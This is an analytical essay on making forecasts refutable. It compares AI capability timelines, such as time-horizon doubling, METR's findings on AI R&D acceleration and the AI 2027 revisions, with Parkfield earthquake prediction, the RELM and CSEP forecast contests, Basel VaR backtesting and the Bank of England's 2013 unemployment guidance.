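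The group's later model predicts the arrival of an "automated coder", meaning AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In their April *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 because of METR's new tasks and newly tested models. He had also lowered the 80% horizon required of an automated coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a four-month doubling time, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months. Lowering it was a judgment that no agreed measurement required, and a reader applying the model strictly could not have predicted it.

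By August the authors considered time horizons a weak foundation, since nobody knew what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite one would do. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Their simplest model assumes that the uplift above 1 grows exponentially:

months = d · log₂[(U_AC − 1) / (U_now − 1)]

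U_now is the present uplift, U_AC is the uplift from an automated coder, and d is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo estimated these at 2, 20 and 5, which gives 21 months, or May 2028. His rough lower bound for the present uplift was 1.04, from a METR study that probably underestimated the uplift. With that value, the formula gives 44 months, or spring 2030. After weighing several methods, the three authors gave medians of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030. Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070, so hardly anything that happens before 2030 could show it to be wrong.

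Three months later an observation did contradict the model. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on privileged access to the company. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), its main conclusion was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself was probably responsible for most of the increase.

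Five days after METR published, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI's contribution alone multiplied the pace of progress by 1.7. The most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a multiplier that high by November. They reran the model, keeping only simulated histories that matched the new estimate. The median date became February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher, meaning one able to replace a leading company's entire human research staff. Most of their simpler extrapolations pointed to the second half of 2027 or to 2028. All of the forecasters now expect this milestone in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

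Few other timelines make a forecast precise enough to fail so clearly, or have authors who revise it so quickly. But these authors did not say in advance how improbable an observation must be for the model to count as wrong. The observation is also hard to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If the true speedup is 1.3, the bottom of METR's range, the model's error is much smaller.

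*AI 2027* now looks too fast overall but too slow in one respect. In August its authors judged that reality was moving at 70–90% of the scenario's overall pace. In November they judged that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. Someone who had promised to abandon the scenario "if progress falls behind" could defend either abandoning it or keeping it.

### Telling a four-month doubling from a seven-month one

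Suppose the best model has a 50% horizon of ten hours. One forecaster expects the horizon to double every seven months, as it did on average from 2019 to 2025, and another expects it to double every four months.

| Months from now | Seven-month doubling | Four-month doubling | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 18 hours | 28 hours | 1.6 |
| 9.3 | 25 hours | 50 hours | 2 |
| 12 | 33 hours | 80 hours | 2.4 |
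| 18.7 | 63 hours | 254 hours | 4 |

After t months, the ratio between the two forecasts is:

ratio = 2^(t/4 − t/7) = 2^(3t/28)

The ratio between the two forecasts reaches two after about 9.3 months. If a reading can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the ranges around the forecasts overlap until the ratio reaches four, which takes almost 19 months. By then even the slower forecast is at 63 hours, far above the 16 hours that METR's older tasks could reliably measure.

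Averaging four readings with independent errors halves the error on a logarithmic scale, so the ranges would separate after 9.3 months. But METR tests every model on largely the same tasks, so some of the errors are shared. A shared error that changes every horizon by the same factor cancels when a forecaster divides a later reading by an earlier one, but an error that affects only long tasks could look exactly like a change in the trend.

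A reasonable forecast range can easily cover both trends. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher recalls predicting in January 2026 that the best 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th to 80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and the researcher judged the forecast too conservative. Starting from 12 hours in February, doubling every seven months gives about 32 hours by December, which is still inside the range, while doubling every four months gives 68, which is well outside it.

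A developer often has to act before measurements can distinguish the two trends. Suppose models become dangerous at a horizon of 80 hours and safeguards take six months to build. On the faster trend, models reach 80 hours in month 12, so work on safeguards must start by month 6. The forecasts for month 6 are 18 and 28 hours, and a reading of 22 would fit either. The developer therefore has to plan for the faster trend and choose a reading at which work begins. On that trend, the true horizon is 28 hours when six months remain, but a reading might be half the true value, so work should begin at a reading of 14 hours.

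On the faster trend, work then begins in month 2 if the readings are accurate, or in month 6, just in time, if they are half the true value. On the slower trend, with accurate readings, work begins in month 3.5 and the safeguards are ready almost a year early. The developer can decide in advance whether to accept finishing that early because it doesn't know which trend is right. Waiting for the trends to separate is safe only if the response takes no more than a few weeks.

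### Eighteen months of forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts of AI progress from the previous 18 months with what happened. Superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting geopolitical events) and the general public underestimated it the most. AI experts came closer but also expected too little. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd reckons that expecting their six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have worked well.

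| Quantity | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

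Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most, so the typical forecaster missed by more than the table shows. The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open problem of the stature of the Millennium Prize Problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

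Todd traces his errors partly to not knowing, early in 2025, whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue. He therefore often forecast a point halfway between the faster and slower trends. In the ten-hour example, the midpoint after a year on a logarithmic scale is 51 hours, which is wrong by a factor of 1.6 whichever trend is right. Forecasting the midpoint limits the worst error, but a safety plan needs to protect against the faster trend. Todd also failed to appreciate that, when scores grow exponentially, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

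Todd scored his own forecasts along with everyone else's. Much of the evidence comes from mathematics and coding, where computers can check answers. Most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on GDP or employment by now. So the record supports shorter timelines for abilities that resemble these tests, but gives much less support to shorter timelines for effects on the whole economy.

### Why slower chip growth did not slow the models

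Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration in several measures of ability, apparently beginning with the reasoning models of 2024. Forecasters who start from chip supply had reason to expect a slowdown instead. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023.

Growing chip sales alone cannot explain this. Each year's sales still add more computing power than the previous year's, but a steady exponential trend in ability normally needs compute to keep multiplying at the same rate. If training compute had slowed as much as chip sales, better methods would have had to supply an extra factor of 2.4 every year (6 divided by 2.5) to keep effective compute growing at its old pace.

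Part of the gain came from reinforcement learning, but as Ord argued, that source should weaken as it takes up more of the total compute. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's January update, predicted that time horizons would return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. So far progress has sped up instead. Pretraining improved again in 2026, and if METR is right about Anthropic, research done by AI also contributed. Chips also became better suited to running models. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, which allowed more reasoning and more automated experiments.

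The evidence doesn't show how much each cause contributed, so a timeline built on compute should forecast chip supply and progress per unit of compute separately. The slowdown in chip sales was a reason to lower the forecast for chip supply. It justified lengthening the whole timeline only if the forecast for progress per unit of compute was also right, and that forecast was too low.

### What would change a sceptic's mind

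Epoch AI cautions that tasks whose answers are hard to check may not have sped up as much, and sceptics build on this point. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on AI's performance on real work inside OpenAI and Google. His extrapolation put the best 80% horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September, while the companies' own figures imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. The gaps were smaller when he compared the same models, but still 33-fold and 41-fold.

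The OpenAI data come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October agents working without human help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

These four figures are enough for a rough version of METR's calculation. A logistic curve through the midpoints of the two bands puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. The 80% estimates are extrapolated far beyond the data, but they agree with Naam's reading that reliable performance has improved slowly. The two camps may be describing the same agents, which now sometimes manage much longer tasks but still often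 fail at short ones. For a safety planner, the 50% figure matters if an attacker can try repeatedly and keep what works, while the 80% figure is more relevant to when a company could do without its engineers.

Naam acknowledges the objection that some tasks in the companies' data may be impossible. If agents cannot finish a quarter of the tasks however capable they become, they will never reach 80%, and a flat line at 75% will not show whether they are still improving.

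Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who expect AI to transform society gradually, made predictions in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that could be proved wrong. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor was not surprised by METR's November results on open-ended tasks and said that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

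| Part | AI Futures Project, 2026 | Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | AI speeds up AI research roughly as the model describes | People are already close to the limit of what is possible at these tasks |
| Measured quantity | AI's contribution to the pace of progress | AI's performance against trained people |
| Forecast and range | Probabilities for each date and speedup | No meaningful advantage for AI; no range |
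| Deviation that counts | None set in advance | "Meaningfully", without a number or date |
| Revision | None promised; the authors reran the model in November | None attached to the prediction |
| Who decides | The authors | Nobody named |

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is easier to understand than a simulation with many parameters, and it concerns abilities that matter outside software. But unless it specifies a margin, a date and a consequence, either side could dispute the result for years. A rising time horizon doesn't contradict the prediction, because their argument concerns the limits of particular tasks and how quickly society adopts new technology.

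Naam's argument could easily become a condition that binds both sides. The 80% horizon at OpenAI will be about 26 minutes in October 2027 if it grows as slowly as the rough calculation suggests, and a little over two hours if it doubles every four months. The two sides could agree that the sceptics will shorten their timelines if the result is above one hour, and that the forecasters will lengthen theirs if it is below. An outside evaluator would have to choose the tasks before the year began and remove any that a skilled person could not finish alone.

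## Earthquake forecasting: Parkfield and prospective testing

In the mid-1980s, two scientists at the US Geological Survey forecast that an earthquake would strike near Parkfield, a thinly populated part of central California, before 1993, but it did not come until September 2004. Since 2006, seismologists have run contests between rival forecasts, agreeing beforehand on the test and who will judge it.

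### A timetable from six earthquakes

Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck the San Andreas fault near Parkfield in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, on average 21.9 years apart. The 1934 and 1966 earthquakes had the same epicentre, and each came 17 minutes after the same kind of foreshock. Bakun and Lindh argued in *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment* (1985) that this section of the fault repeatedly produces the same "characteristic" earthquake.

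The intervals were 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years. The last two did not fit a standard model of the time, in which the wait after an earthquake is proportional to how far the fault slipped. The fault had slipped about equally in 1922 and 1934, but the waits that followed were 12 and 32 years. Bakun and Lindh therefore adjusted the model so that stress builds at a constant rate until the fault reaches its breaking point. Something may occasionally set off an earthquake early, as foreshocks perhaps did in 1934, but an earthquake cannot come late.

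They then left out 1934 and fitted a straight line to the other five dates:

date = 1836.2 + 21.7·n

Here n is the earthquake's place in the series, with 1857 as the first. The seventh was due around the start of 1988, with a 95% interval of ±5.2 years.

The interval was narrow because the calculation left out the 1934 earthquake. With all six dates, the same calculation puts the seventh earthquake in 1983, give or take 17 years. 1983 had already passed when the paper appeared. The wider interval would have ended around 2000, before the earthquake happened, so this forecast would have failed too.

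In a note at the end of their paper, Bakun and Lindh called the statistical significance of their interval "extremely limited" because it rested on so few dates. The same note gave two lower estimates of the chance of an earthquake by spring 1993: 67%, from a separate analysis of long-term probabilities, and 31%, which assumed that earthquakes arrive at random with the same average gap. But the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council approved the 95% confidence forecast, the first earthquake prediction it had ever approved, according to *Earthquake prediction lessons from Parkfield Experiment*.

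### What the date made possible

The forecast helped persuade scientists to concentrate their instruments at Parkfield. They used lasers several times a week to measure distances across the fault, and could detect changes of about a millimetre over several kilometres. They also installed nearly 50 instruments to record strong shaking, and put strain gauges in boreholes.

The researchers mainly hoped to find warning signs. In 1966 an irrigation pipe crossing the fault had broken nine hours before the earthquake, which suggested that the fault might slip slowly before it ruptures. Theories differed on whether it had to. Bakun and Lindh wanted to settle this before anyone made a focused effort to record such signs elsewhere, so that later decision depended on one of the experiment's results. They did not say what they would revise if 1993 passed without an earthquake.

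The earthquake had the expected magnitude, but it began at the other end of the section and ruptured in the opposite direction from those of 1922, 1934 and 1966. According to California's seismic network, CISN, it had no foreshocks. *Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake* (Bakun, Aagaard and colleagues, 2005) reported no obvious warning signs either. It concluded that reliable short-term prediction was still impossible and recommended working on forecasts of how strongly the ground will shake, and where. Although the predicted date was wrong, the instruments had provided important evidence about whether such earthquakes give warning.

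Critics blamed the failure on the idea of a characteristic earthquake and on how its supporters had chosen their evidence. *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes* argues that the model rested largely on selected data that may be biased. It also calls the prediction too vague in several respects, since an earthquake matching the general description was reasonably likely to happen by chance. But the model ruled out late earthquakes, so the prediction had clearly failed once its deadline passed without one.

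Later versions of the model are harder to refute because they allow neighbouring sections of the fault to affect each other and have more adjustable parameters. The simplest alternative to regular recurrence is that earthquakes occur at random, every 21.9 years on average. This can account for the 38-year gap from 1966 to 2004 without those additions, since about 17% of gaps would be at least that long.

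### Forecasts lodged before the test

A fault that produces one suitable earthquake every couple of decades gives forecasters little chance to learn from their mistakes. The Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models (RELM) group, formed in 2000, instead held a contest to forecast smaller earthquakes across California and its surroundings from January 2006 to the end of 2010. The organisers set the minimum magnitude at about 5 because they could expect at least 20 such earthquakes in five years, compared with about two of magnitude 6 or more (Lee, Turcotte and colleagues, 2011, *Results of the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models (RELM) test of earthquake forecasts*).

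The group encouraged researchers to submit competing models instead of agreeing on one. Every team divided the region into the same 7,682 cells, each about ten kilometres across, and stated how many earthquakes it expected in each cell and magnitude range. The participants also agreed in advance on the earthquake catalogue, the tests and a 5% significance level. An independent testing centre scored the forecasts automatically. The centre time-stamped each submission and tested it only on later earthquakes, as Schorlemmer, Zechar and colleagues describe in *First Results of the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models Experiment*.

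One team found errors in its forecast after the contest began. The centre accepted a corrected version in November 2006 but scored it only from that date, and it kept scoring the original. A company that replaced a faulty forecast under this rule would still be scored on the first one.

### The number test, step by step

The simplest test asks whether a forecast gave about the right number of earthquakes. It uses the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count when events happen independently at a known average rate:

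P(x) = λ^x · e^(−λ) / x!

Here λ is the forecast number and x is a possible count. Suppose a team expects four earthquakes.

1. Add up the forecasts for all cells to get λ = 4.
2. Count the earthquakes that occur.
3. Calculate the probability of seeing that many or fewer if the forecast is right.
4. Reject the forecast if this probability is below 2.5% or above 97.5%.

| Earthquakes observed | Probability of that many or fewer | Result |
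|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | Rejected, forecast too high |
| 1 | 9.2% | Passes |
| 4 | 62.9% | Passes |
| 7 | 94.9% | Passes |
| 8 | 97.9% | Rejected, forecast too low |

If the forecast is four earthquakes, any count from one to seven passes, so a pass is weak evidence that the forecast is right. Even if the true rate were eight, the forecast would still pass about 45% of the time. A forecast of 40 would almost never pass if the true rate were 80. The organisers therefore needed a minimum magnitude low enough to include enough earthquakes.

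The number test doesn't measure where the earthquakes happen. The likelihood test adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the forecast gave to what happened in each cell and magnitude range. A computer then simulates thousands of possible outcomes, assuming the forecast is right. If the real sum is lower than almost all of the simulated ones, the forecast fails. The location test works the same way, but first rescales the forecast so that an error in the total number of earthquakes doesn't count. To compare two forecasts, the centre checks which gave the higher probability to the earthquakes that happened, and whether the difference could be luck.

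### Who won, and by which score

By the end of the five years, 31 earthquakes had occurred in the test region. Zechar, Schorlemmer and colleagues (2013), in *Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models I*, compared 17 forecasts and found that the best was by Helmstetter, Kagan and Jackson, who had forecast about 35 earthquakes. Their forecast assumed that larger earthquakes tend to happen where small ones have happened before, and it contained no timetable.

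The choice of score could change the winner. In a comparison by Lee and colleagues, the winning forecast gave the highest average probability to the 22 cells where earthquakes had occurred, about ten times what a random forecast would have given. But a forecast by Holliday and others gave the highest probability of any team in eight of the 22 cells, twice as many as the winner. Five of the seven people who wrote the comparison had also helped to make the Holliday forecast. They reported the scores on which it lost, but the overlap shows why competitors should not choose the score after seeing the results.

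The five-year test was also rather short. Halfway through, five of the twelve forecasts that excluded aftershocks had failed the number test, but only two of the same twelve failed in a comparison that started in November 2006 so that it could include the corrected forecast. Schorlemmer and colleagues warned that even the full five years would probably be too short for a final verdict.

### Eleven years of daily forecasts

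RELM's successor, the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), has extended the method to other countries. It also took over running the models from the forecasters. Research teams submitted their code, and the testing centre ran it every day without them, giving every model the same data (Serafini, Bayona and colleagues, 2025, *A benchmark database of ten years of prospective next-day earthquake forecasts*).

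*Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California* (Bayona, Serafini and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the results from August 2007 to August 2018. During that time the models produced 51,625 next-day forecasts, and 597 earthquakes of about magnitude 4 or more occurred. The main comparison covered 21 models.

Only two of the 21 models passed the Poisson number test. When Bayona and colleagues used a distribution with a wider spread, 20 passed. One model forecast about 678 earthquakes, and 579 occurred. That is below the Poisson range of about 627 to 729, so the model failed the Poisson test, but it passed the test with the wider distribution.

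The wider range is more realistic because earthquakes set off other earthquakes, so they are not independent. Between 1932 and 2004, California averaged 15.45 earthquakes of about magnitude 5 or more in each two-and-a-half-year period, with a standard deviation of ten. A Poisson distribution would give a standard deviation of only four. Schorlemmer and colleagues had pointed this out before the first contest ended, so the later evaluators had good reason to change the test. Still, a range wide enough for nearly every model to pass does little to separate good models from mediocre ones.

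Fifteen of the 21 models forecast locations acceptably, and newer models tended to do better than older ones. But on the days when four major bursts of activity began, every forecast was too low. The models are much better at forecasting aftershocks than the large earthquakes that cause them.

In *Critical questions about CSEP, in the spirit of Dave, Yan, and Ilya*, Schoenberg and Schorlemmer, who helped design the tests, consider it a serious weakness that the usual score gives as much credit for forecasting a magnitude 3 earthquake as for a magnitude 7. They suggest a score that concentrates on the largest 5% of earthquakes. They also know of no case in which CSEP has influenced the fault-based parts of official hazard models, which account for most of the estimated danger. They still call the programme "a kind of gold standard" for statistical testing, because strict testing on future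 data makes it hard for models that merely fit past data to do well.

### What carries over to AI

AI developers could submit forecasts to an independent centre in the same way. Outsiders would then not have to trust a developer's own account of what it predicted and when, as they had to with OpenAI's predictions for GPT-4. A developer could submit its forecasting code before a training run, and the centre could apply it to the finished model and publish the score. If the developer found a mistake, it could add a corrected forecast without withdrawing the old one.

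A centre could also test rival timelines against the same results. Suppose one forecaster expects time horizons to double every four months and another expects them to double every seven. Both state their probabilities for the same ranges of next year's horizon, measured on the same version of the test. If the result falls in a range that the first forecaster gave 40% and the second gave 10%, the evidence favours the first by four to one. Five independent results like this would favour the first by about 1,000 to one.

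AI results are rarely that independent, however. One new training method can raise scores on dozens of benchmarks within weeks, much as a single large earthquake in Mexico in April 2010 and its aftershocks made up nine or ten of the 31 earthquakes in the RELM test. A forecaster who counts each of those higher scores as a separate surprise is wrongly assuming independence, as the Poisson test does.

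The critics' point about large earthquakes also applies to AI forecasting. A testing centre would mostly score forecasts of ordinary benchmarks, because benchmarks produce results often enough to test the forecasts. A good record on benchmarks would be weak evidence that a forecaster can anticipate the first model able to help with a biological weapon.

Unlike earthquakes, AI developers respond to forecasts. If a forecast of a dangerous model leads a company to pause, the model does not appear, and the forecast looks wrong because the company acted on it. A developer can also make a forecast come true by stopping training when its model's loss reaches the forecast value. Forecasters can address the first problem with conditional forecasts, such as a score for any model trained with 10^26 FLOP by a certain date. If nobody trains one, the forecast is void. The centre would have to decide whether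 the condition had been met, since a company facing an embarrassing result could stop just short of 10^26 FLOP.

Earthquake data are also public, so anyone can repeat the scoring. But much of the evidence about AI comes from unreleased models that only their developers can examine. Even when Anthropic gave METR access in October 2026, it redacted most of the key evidence. A testing centre would need the right to publish whether each forecast passed, even if the underlying measurements stayed secret.

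## Banking: tests of risk models and the Bank of England's 2013 guidance

A bank whose risk model fails a test must hold more capital (the shareholders' money that absorbs its losses) under a schedule that regulators agreed in 1996, whereas seismologists face no fixed penalty when their forecasts fail. The Bank of England also announced conditions in advance when it promised in August 2013 to keep interest rates low until unemployment had fallen to 7%. Unemployment reached that level about two and a half years sooner than the Bank had forecast, and the Bank then judged that rates should stay unchanged.

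### How a bank forecasts its losses

*Value at risk* (VaR) is an estimate of how much a bank could lose on its investments over a set period, at a stated level of confidence. A bank that puts its one-day 99% VaR at £10 million expects to lose more than that on one trading day in a hundred. VaR does not measure how far the loss on such a day could exceed £10 million.

Banks calculate VaR with their own models. O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, studied five large US banks, three of which applied past market movements to their current investments. A bank using this method with 500 days of history calculates what it would have gained or lost on each day and takes roughly the fifth-worst result as its 99% VaR.

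Regulators use VaR to set a bank's capital requirement, so a bank saves money by reporting a low figure. Under the 1996 rules, the requirement was the ten-day VaR times a multiplier of at least three. A bank that halved its VaR would halve its requirement, even if the drop came from a worse model rather than safer investments.

### The traffic-light test

The Basle Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) sets out a check on these models. The committee, which agrees standards for bank regulators and now spells its name Basel, wanted each bank to compare every day's result with the VaR it had forecast. A loss larger than the VaR is an exception. Every quarter the bank counts its exceptions over the past twelve months, or about 250 trading days. An accurate 99% model should produce 2.5 of them on average. The probability of exactly x exceptions is:

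P(x) = C(250, x) · 0.01^x · 0.99^(250−x)

C(250, x) is the number of ways to choose x days out of 250. The formula assumes that an exception on one day does not make another more likely. The probabilities of zero to four exceptions add up to 89.2%, so an accurate model has a 10.8% chance of five or more. Its chance of ten or more is about 0.03%.

The committee called zero to four exceptions the green zone, five to nine yellow, and ten or more red. Its error tables give the chance that models of different quality land in each zone:

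| Share of days the model really covers | Average exceptions a year | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

No single cutoff for exceptions works well. If regulators failed every model with five or more, they would fail about one in nine accurate models each year. If they failed only those with ten or more, they would pass 78% of the models that cover only 97% of days. Such a model underestimates a bank's 99% VaR by about a fifth if daily results follow a normal distribution.

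The committee therefore made the response depend on the strength of the evidence. In the green zone, nothing happens. In the yellow zone, the supervisor should normally raise the multiplier unless the bank can show that its model is sound, for instance by testing each trading unit separately. In the red zone, the multiplier rises automatically, and the bank must start improving its model immediately.

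| Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier set in 1996 | Current multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 3.40 | 1.70 |
| 6 | 3.50 | 1.76 |
| 7 | 3.65 | 1.83 |
| 8 | 3.75 | 1.88 |
| 9 | 3.85 | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | 4.00 | 2.00 |

The current figures come from the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*. They are lower because they multiply a different measure, expected shortfall, which is the average loss on the worst days. The multiplier for a bank in the red zone is still one third higher than for a bank in the green zone.

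The committee chose the increases to compensate for the model's underestimate of losses. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that a model covers losses on 98% of days. Under a normal distribution, the 99% VaR is about 13% larger than the 98% VaR, which matches the increase in the multiplier from 3.00 to 3.40. Real markets produce extreme losses more often than a normal distribution predicts, so the true shortfall may be larger.

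The test has all six parts of a refutation condition, and regulators have since made it harder to evade. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, a bank calculates its daily result twice, once from its actual trading and once as if it had kept the previous evening's investments unchanged, and the higher count of exceptions applies. A day with missing data counts as an exception. A trading desk with more than twelve exceptions in a year at the 99% level must switch from its own model to the regulators' standard method. AI developers could adopt the rule on missing data by counting a round as a score above the forecast range if the developer skipped a scheduled test or its benchmark could no longer measure its best model.

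### What the exceptions of 2007 and 2008 showed

In the third quarter of 2007, as the American mortgage market collapsed, the Swiss bank UBS had 16 exceptions, its first since 1998, according to FX Markets' *VAR exceptions rise in third quarter*. An accurate model would average fewer than one a quarter. Credit Suisse had seven, compared with two in the first half of the year.

The five banks in O'Brien and Szerszen's study followed the same pattern. Before June 2007 they had almost no exceptions, because their VaR figures were about twice as high as they needed to be. During the crisis they had far too many, bunched together. The two periods offset each other, so four of the five banks had exception rates statistically indistinguishable from 1% over the whole period, and those four models would have passed a test based on the long-run average. Counting exceptions over only the latest twelve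 months avoids much of this problem.

The models adjusted slowly because they relied on market data from the previous one to five years, most of it from calm times. In *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk*, O'Brien and Szerszeń (2017) also tried a statistical method that gives more weight to recent swings in a bank's results. It still had too many exceptions during the crisis, but it had fewer than the banks' models, and its exceptions did not cluster. However, its forecasts changed too much after a large one-day loss. O'Brien and Szerszeń found that the banks' models overstated risk again after the crisis.

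Regulators could have noticed the excessive caution earlier. An accurate model has an 8.1% chance of producing no exceptions in a year, but only about a 0.05% chance of producing none for three years in a row. Three such years would be strong evidence that the model is faulty, yet the bank would stay in the green zone throughout. A one-sided test makes sense when only underestimates of risk endanger depositors, but supervisors who took the long run without exceptions as proof of good modelling would have been misled.

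The committee foresaw in 1996 that a sudden change in markets could cause many exceptions at once. In that case a supervisor might require only that the bank update its model quickly, though the committee wanted this leniency "only under the most extraordinary circumstances". In a crisis, enforcing the penalty makes banks raise capital when it is most expensive, while waiving it leaves their capital requirements based on models that have just failed.

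Banks' incentives made the problem worse. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, examined large American, Canadian and European financial institutions from 2002 to 2013. An accurate model should average 0.63 exceptions a quarter. These banks averaged 0.09 from 2002 to 2006, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009 and 0.15 afterwards. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter. An accurate model's exception rate should not depend on how much capital the bank has, so banks short of capital probably chose assumptions that made their risks look smaller, because this saved capital immediately and any penalty came later.

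Begley and colleagues also found that banks just inside the yellow zone had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just inside the green zone. A bank in the green zone wants to avoid the cost of entering the yellow zone, while a bank already there has less to lose from another exception. Exceptions tend to cluster, so some of this difference could reflect models that were already failing. But the link with low capital remained when the researchers controlled for earlier exceptions, which makes bad modelling less likely to explain the whole pattern.

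An AI developer would face the opposite temptation if it had to delay training whenever its models scored above a forecast, because it could avoid the delay by forecasting extremely fast progress. A bank has a reason not to overstate its risk, because a higher VaR immediately raises its capital requirement. A developer would have a similar reason not to overstate progress if its safeguards were due on the schedule its own forecast implies, since forecasting faster progress would bring the deadline forward.

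### The promise to wait for 7% unemployment

The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee sets Bank Rate, the UK's official interest rate, with the main aim of keeping inflation at 2%. In the summer of 2013 Bank Rate was 0.5% and the economy was beginning a weak recovery. The committee worried that people would expect higher borrowing costs at the first sign of growth. In the Bank of England's *Monetary policy trade-offs and forward guidance* (2013), it stated that it did not intend to raise Bank Rate at least until unemployment, then 7.8%, had fallen to 7%. Any of three "knockouts" would void this guidance:

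- The committee judged that inflation 18 to 24 months ahead was more likely than not to be 2.5% or higher.
- The public's and investors' expectations of medium-term inflation were no longer "sufficiently well anchored".
- The Financial Policy Committee, a separate body at the Bank, judged that low rates seriously threatened financial stability and that regulators could not contain the threat by other means.

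Only the condition on forecast inflation had a numerical threshold. The Bank acknowledged that this condition might not be met when it should be, because the forecast depended partly on the committee's estimate of slack, the spare capacity that lets an economy grow without pushing up prices. If the committee overestimated slack, it would forecast too little inflation. The committee therefore added the condition on expectations, which drew on surveys and market prices.

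The committee chose unemployment as an indicator of slack in the economy, which nobody can observe directly. Growth figures change too much after publication. Early estimates had shown annual growth rising above 3% four times since 1993, and statisticians had revised away two of those rises within six months. Unemployment figures come out monthly and change little after publication, although sampling error leaves them uncertain by about 0.3 percentage points either way.

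The committee called 7% unemployment a threshold rather than a trigger for raising Bank Rate. When unemployment reached it, the committee would reassess the economy and might leave the rate unchanged. This made the Bank's decisions harder to predict, but the committee thought that no single indicator could justify an automatic increase.

### Three years became a few months

The Bank of England's *Inflation Report August 2013* gave even odds that unemployment would reach 7% by the end of its forecast period, about three years away. By November the expected date had moved to the third quarter of 2015, according to City AM's *Bank of England plays down faster fall in unemployment says Capital Economics*.

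| Forecast published | Unemployment | When the Bank expected 7% |
|---|---|---|
| August 2013 | 7.8% (three months to May) | Even odds by the third quarter of 2016 |
| November 2013 | 7.6% (three months to September) | Third quarter of 2015; two-in-five chance by the end of 2014 |
| February 2014 | 7.1% (three months to November) | By spring 2014 |
| May 2014 | 6.9% (three months to February) | Already passed |

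The committee's main error was to overestimate growth in productivity, the output from each hour of work. It had expected companies to meet rising demand partly by getting more from their existing staff, but they hired instead. Suppose output grows 3% a year, the workforce grows 0.5%, and average hours do not change. If productivity grows 2%, employment grows about 1%, and unemployment takes about 21 months to fall from 7.8% to 7%. If productivity does not grow, employment grows 3%, and the same fall takes about four months.

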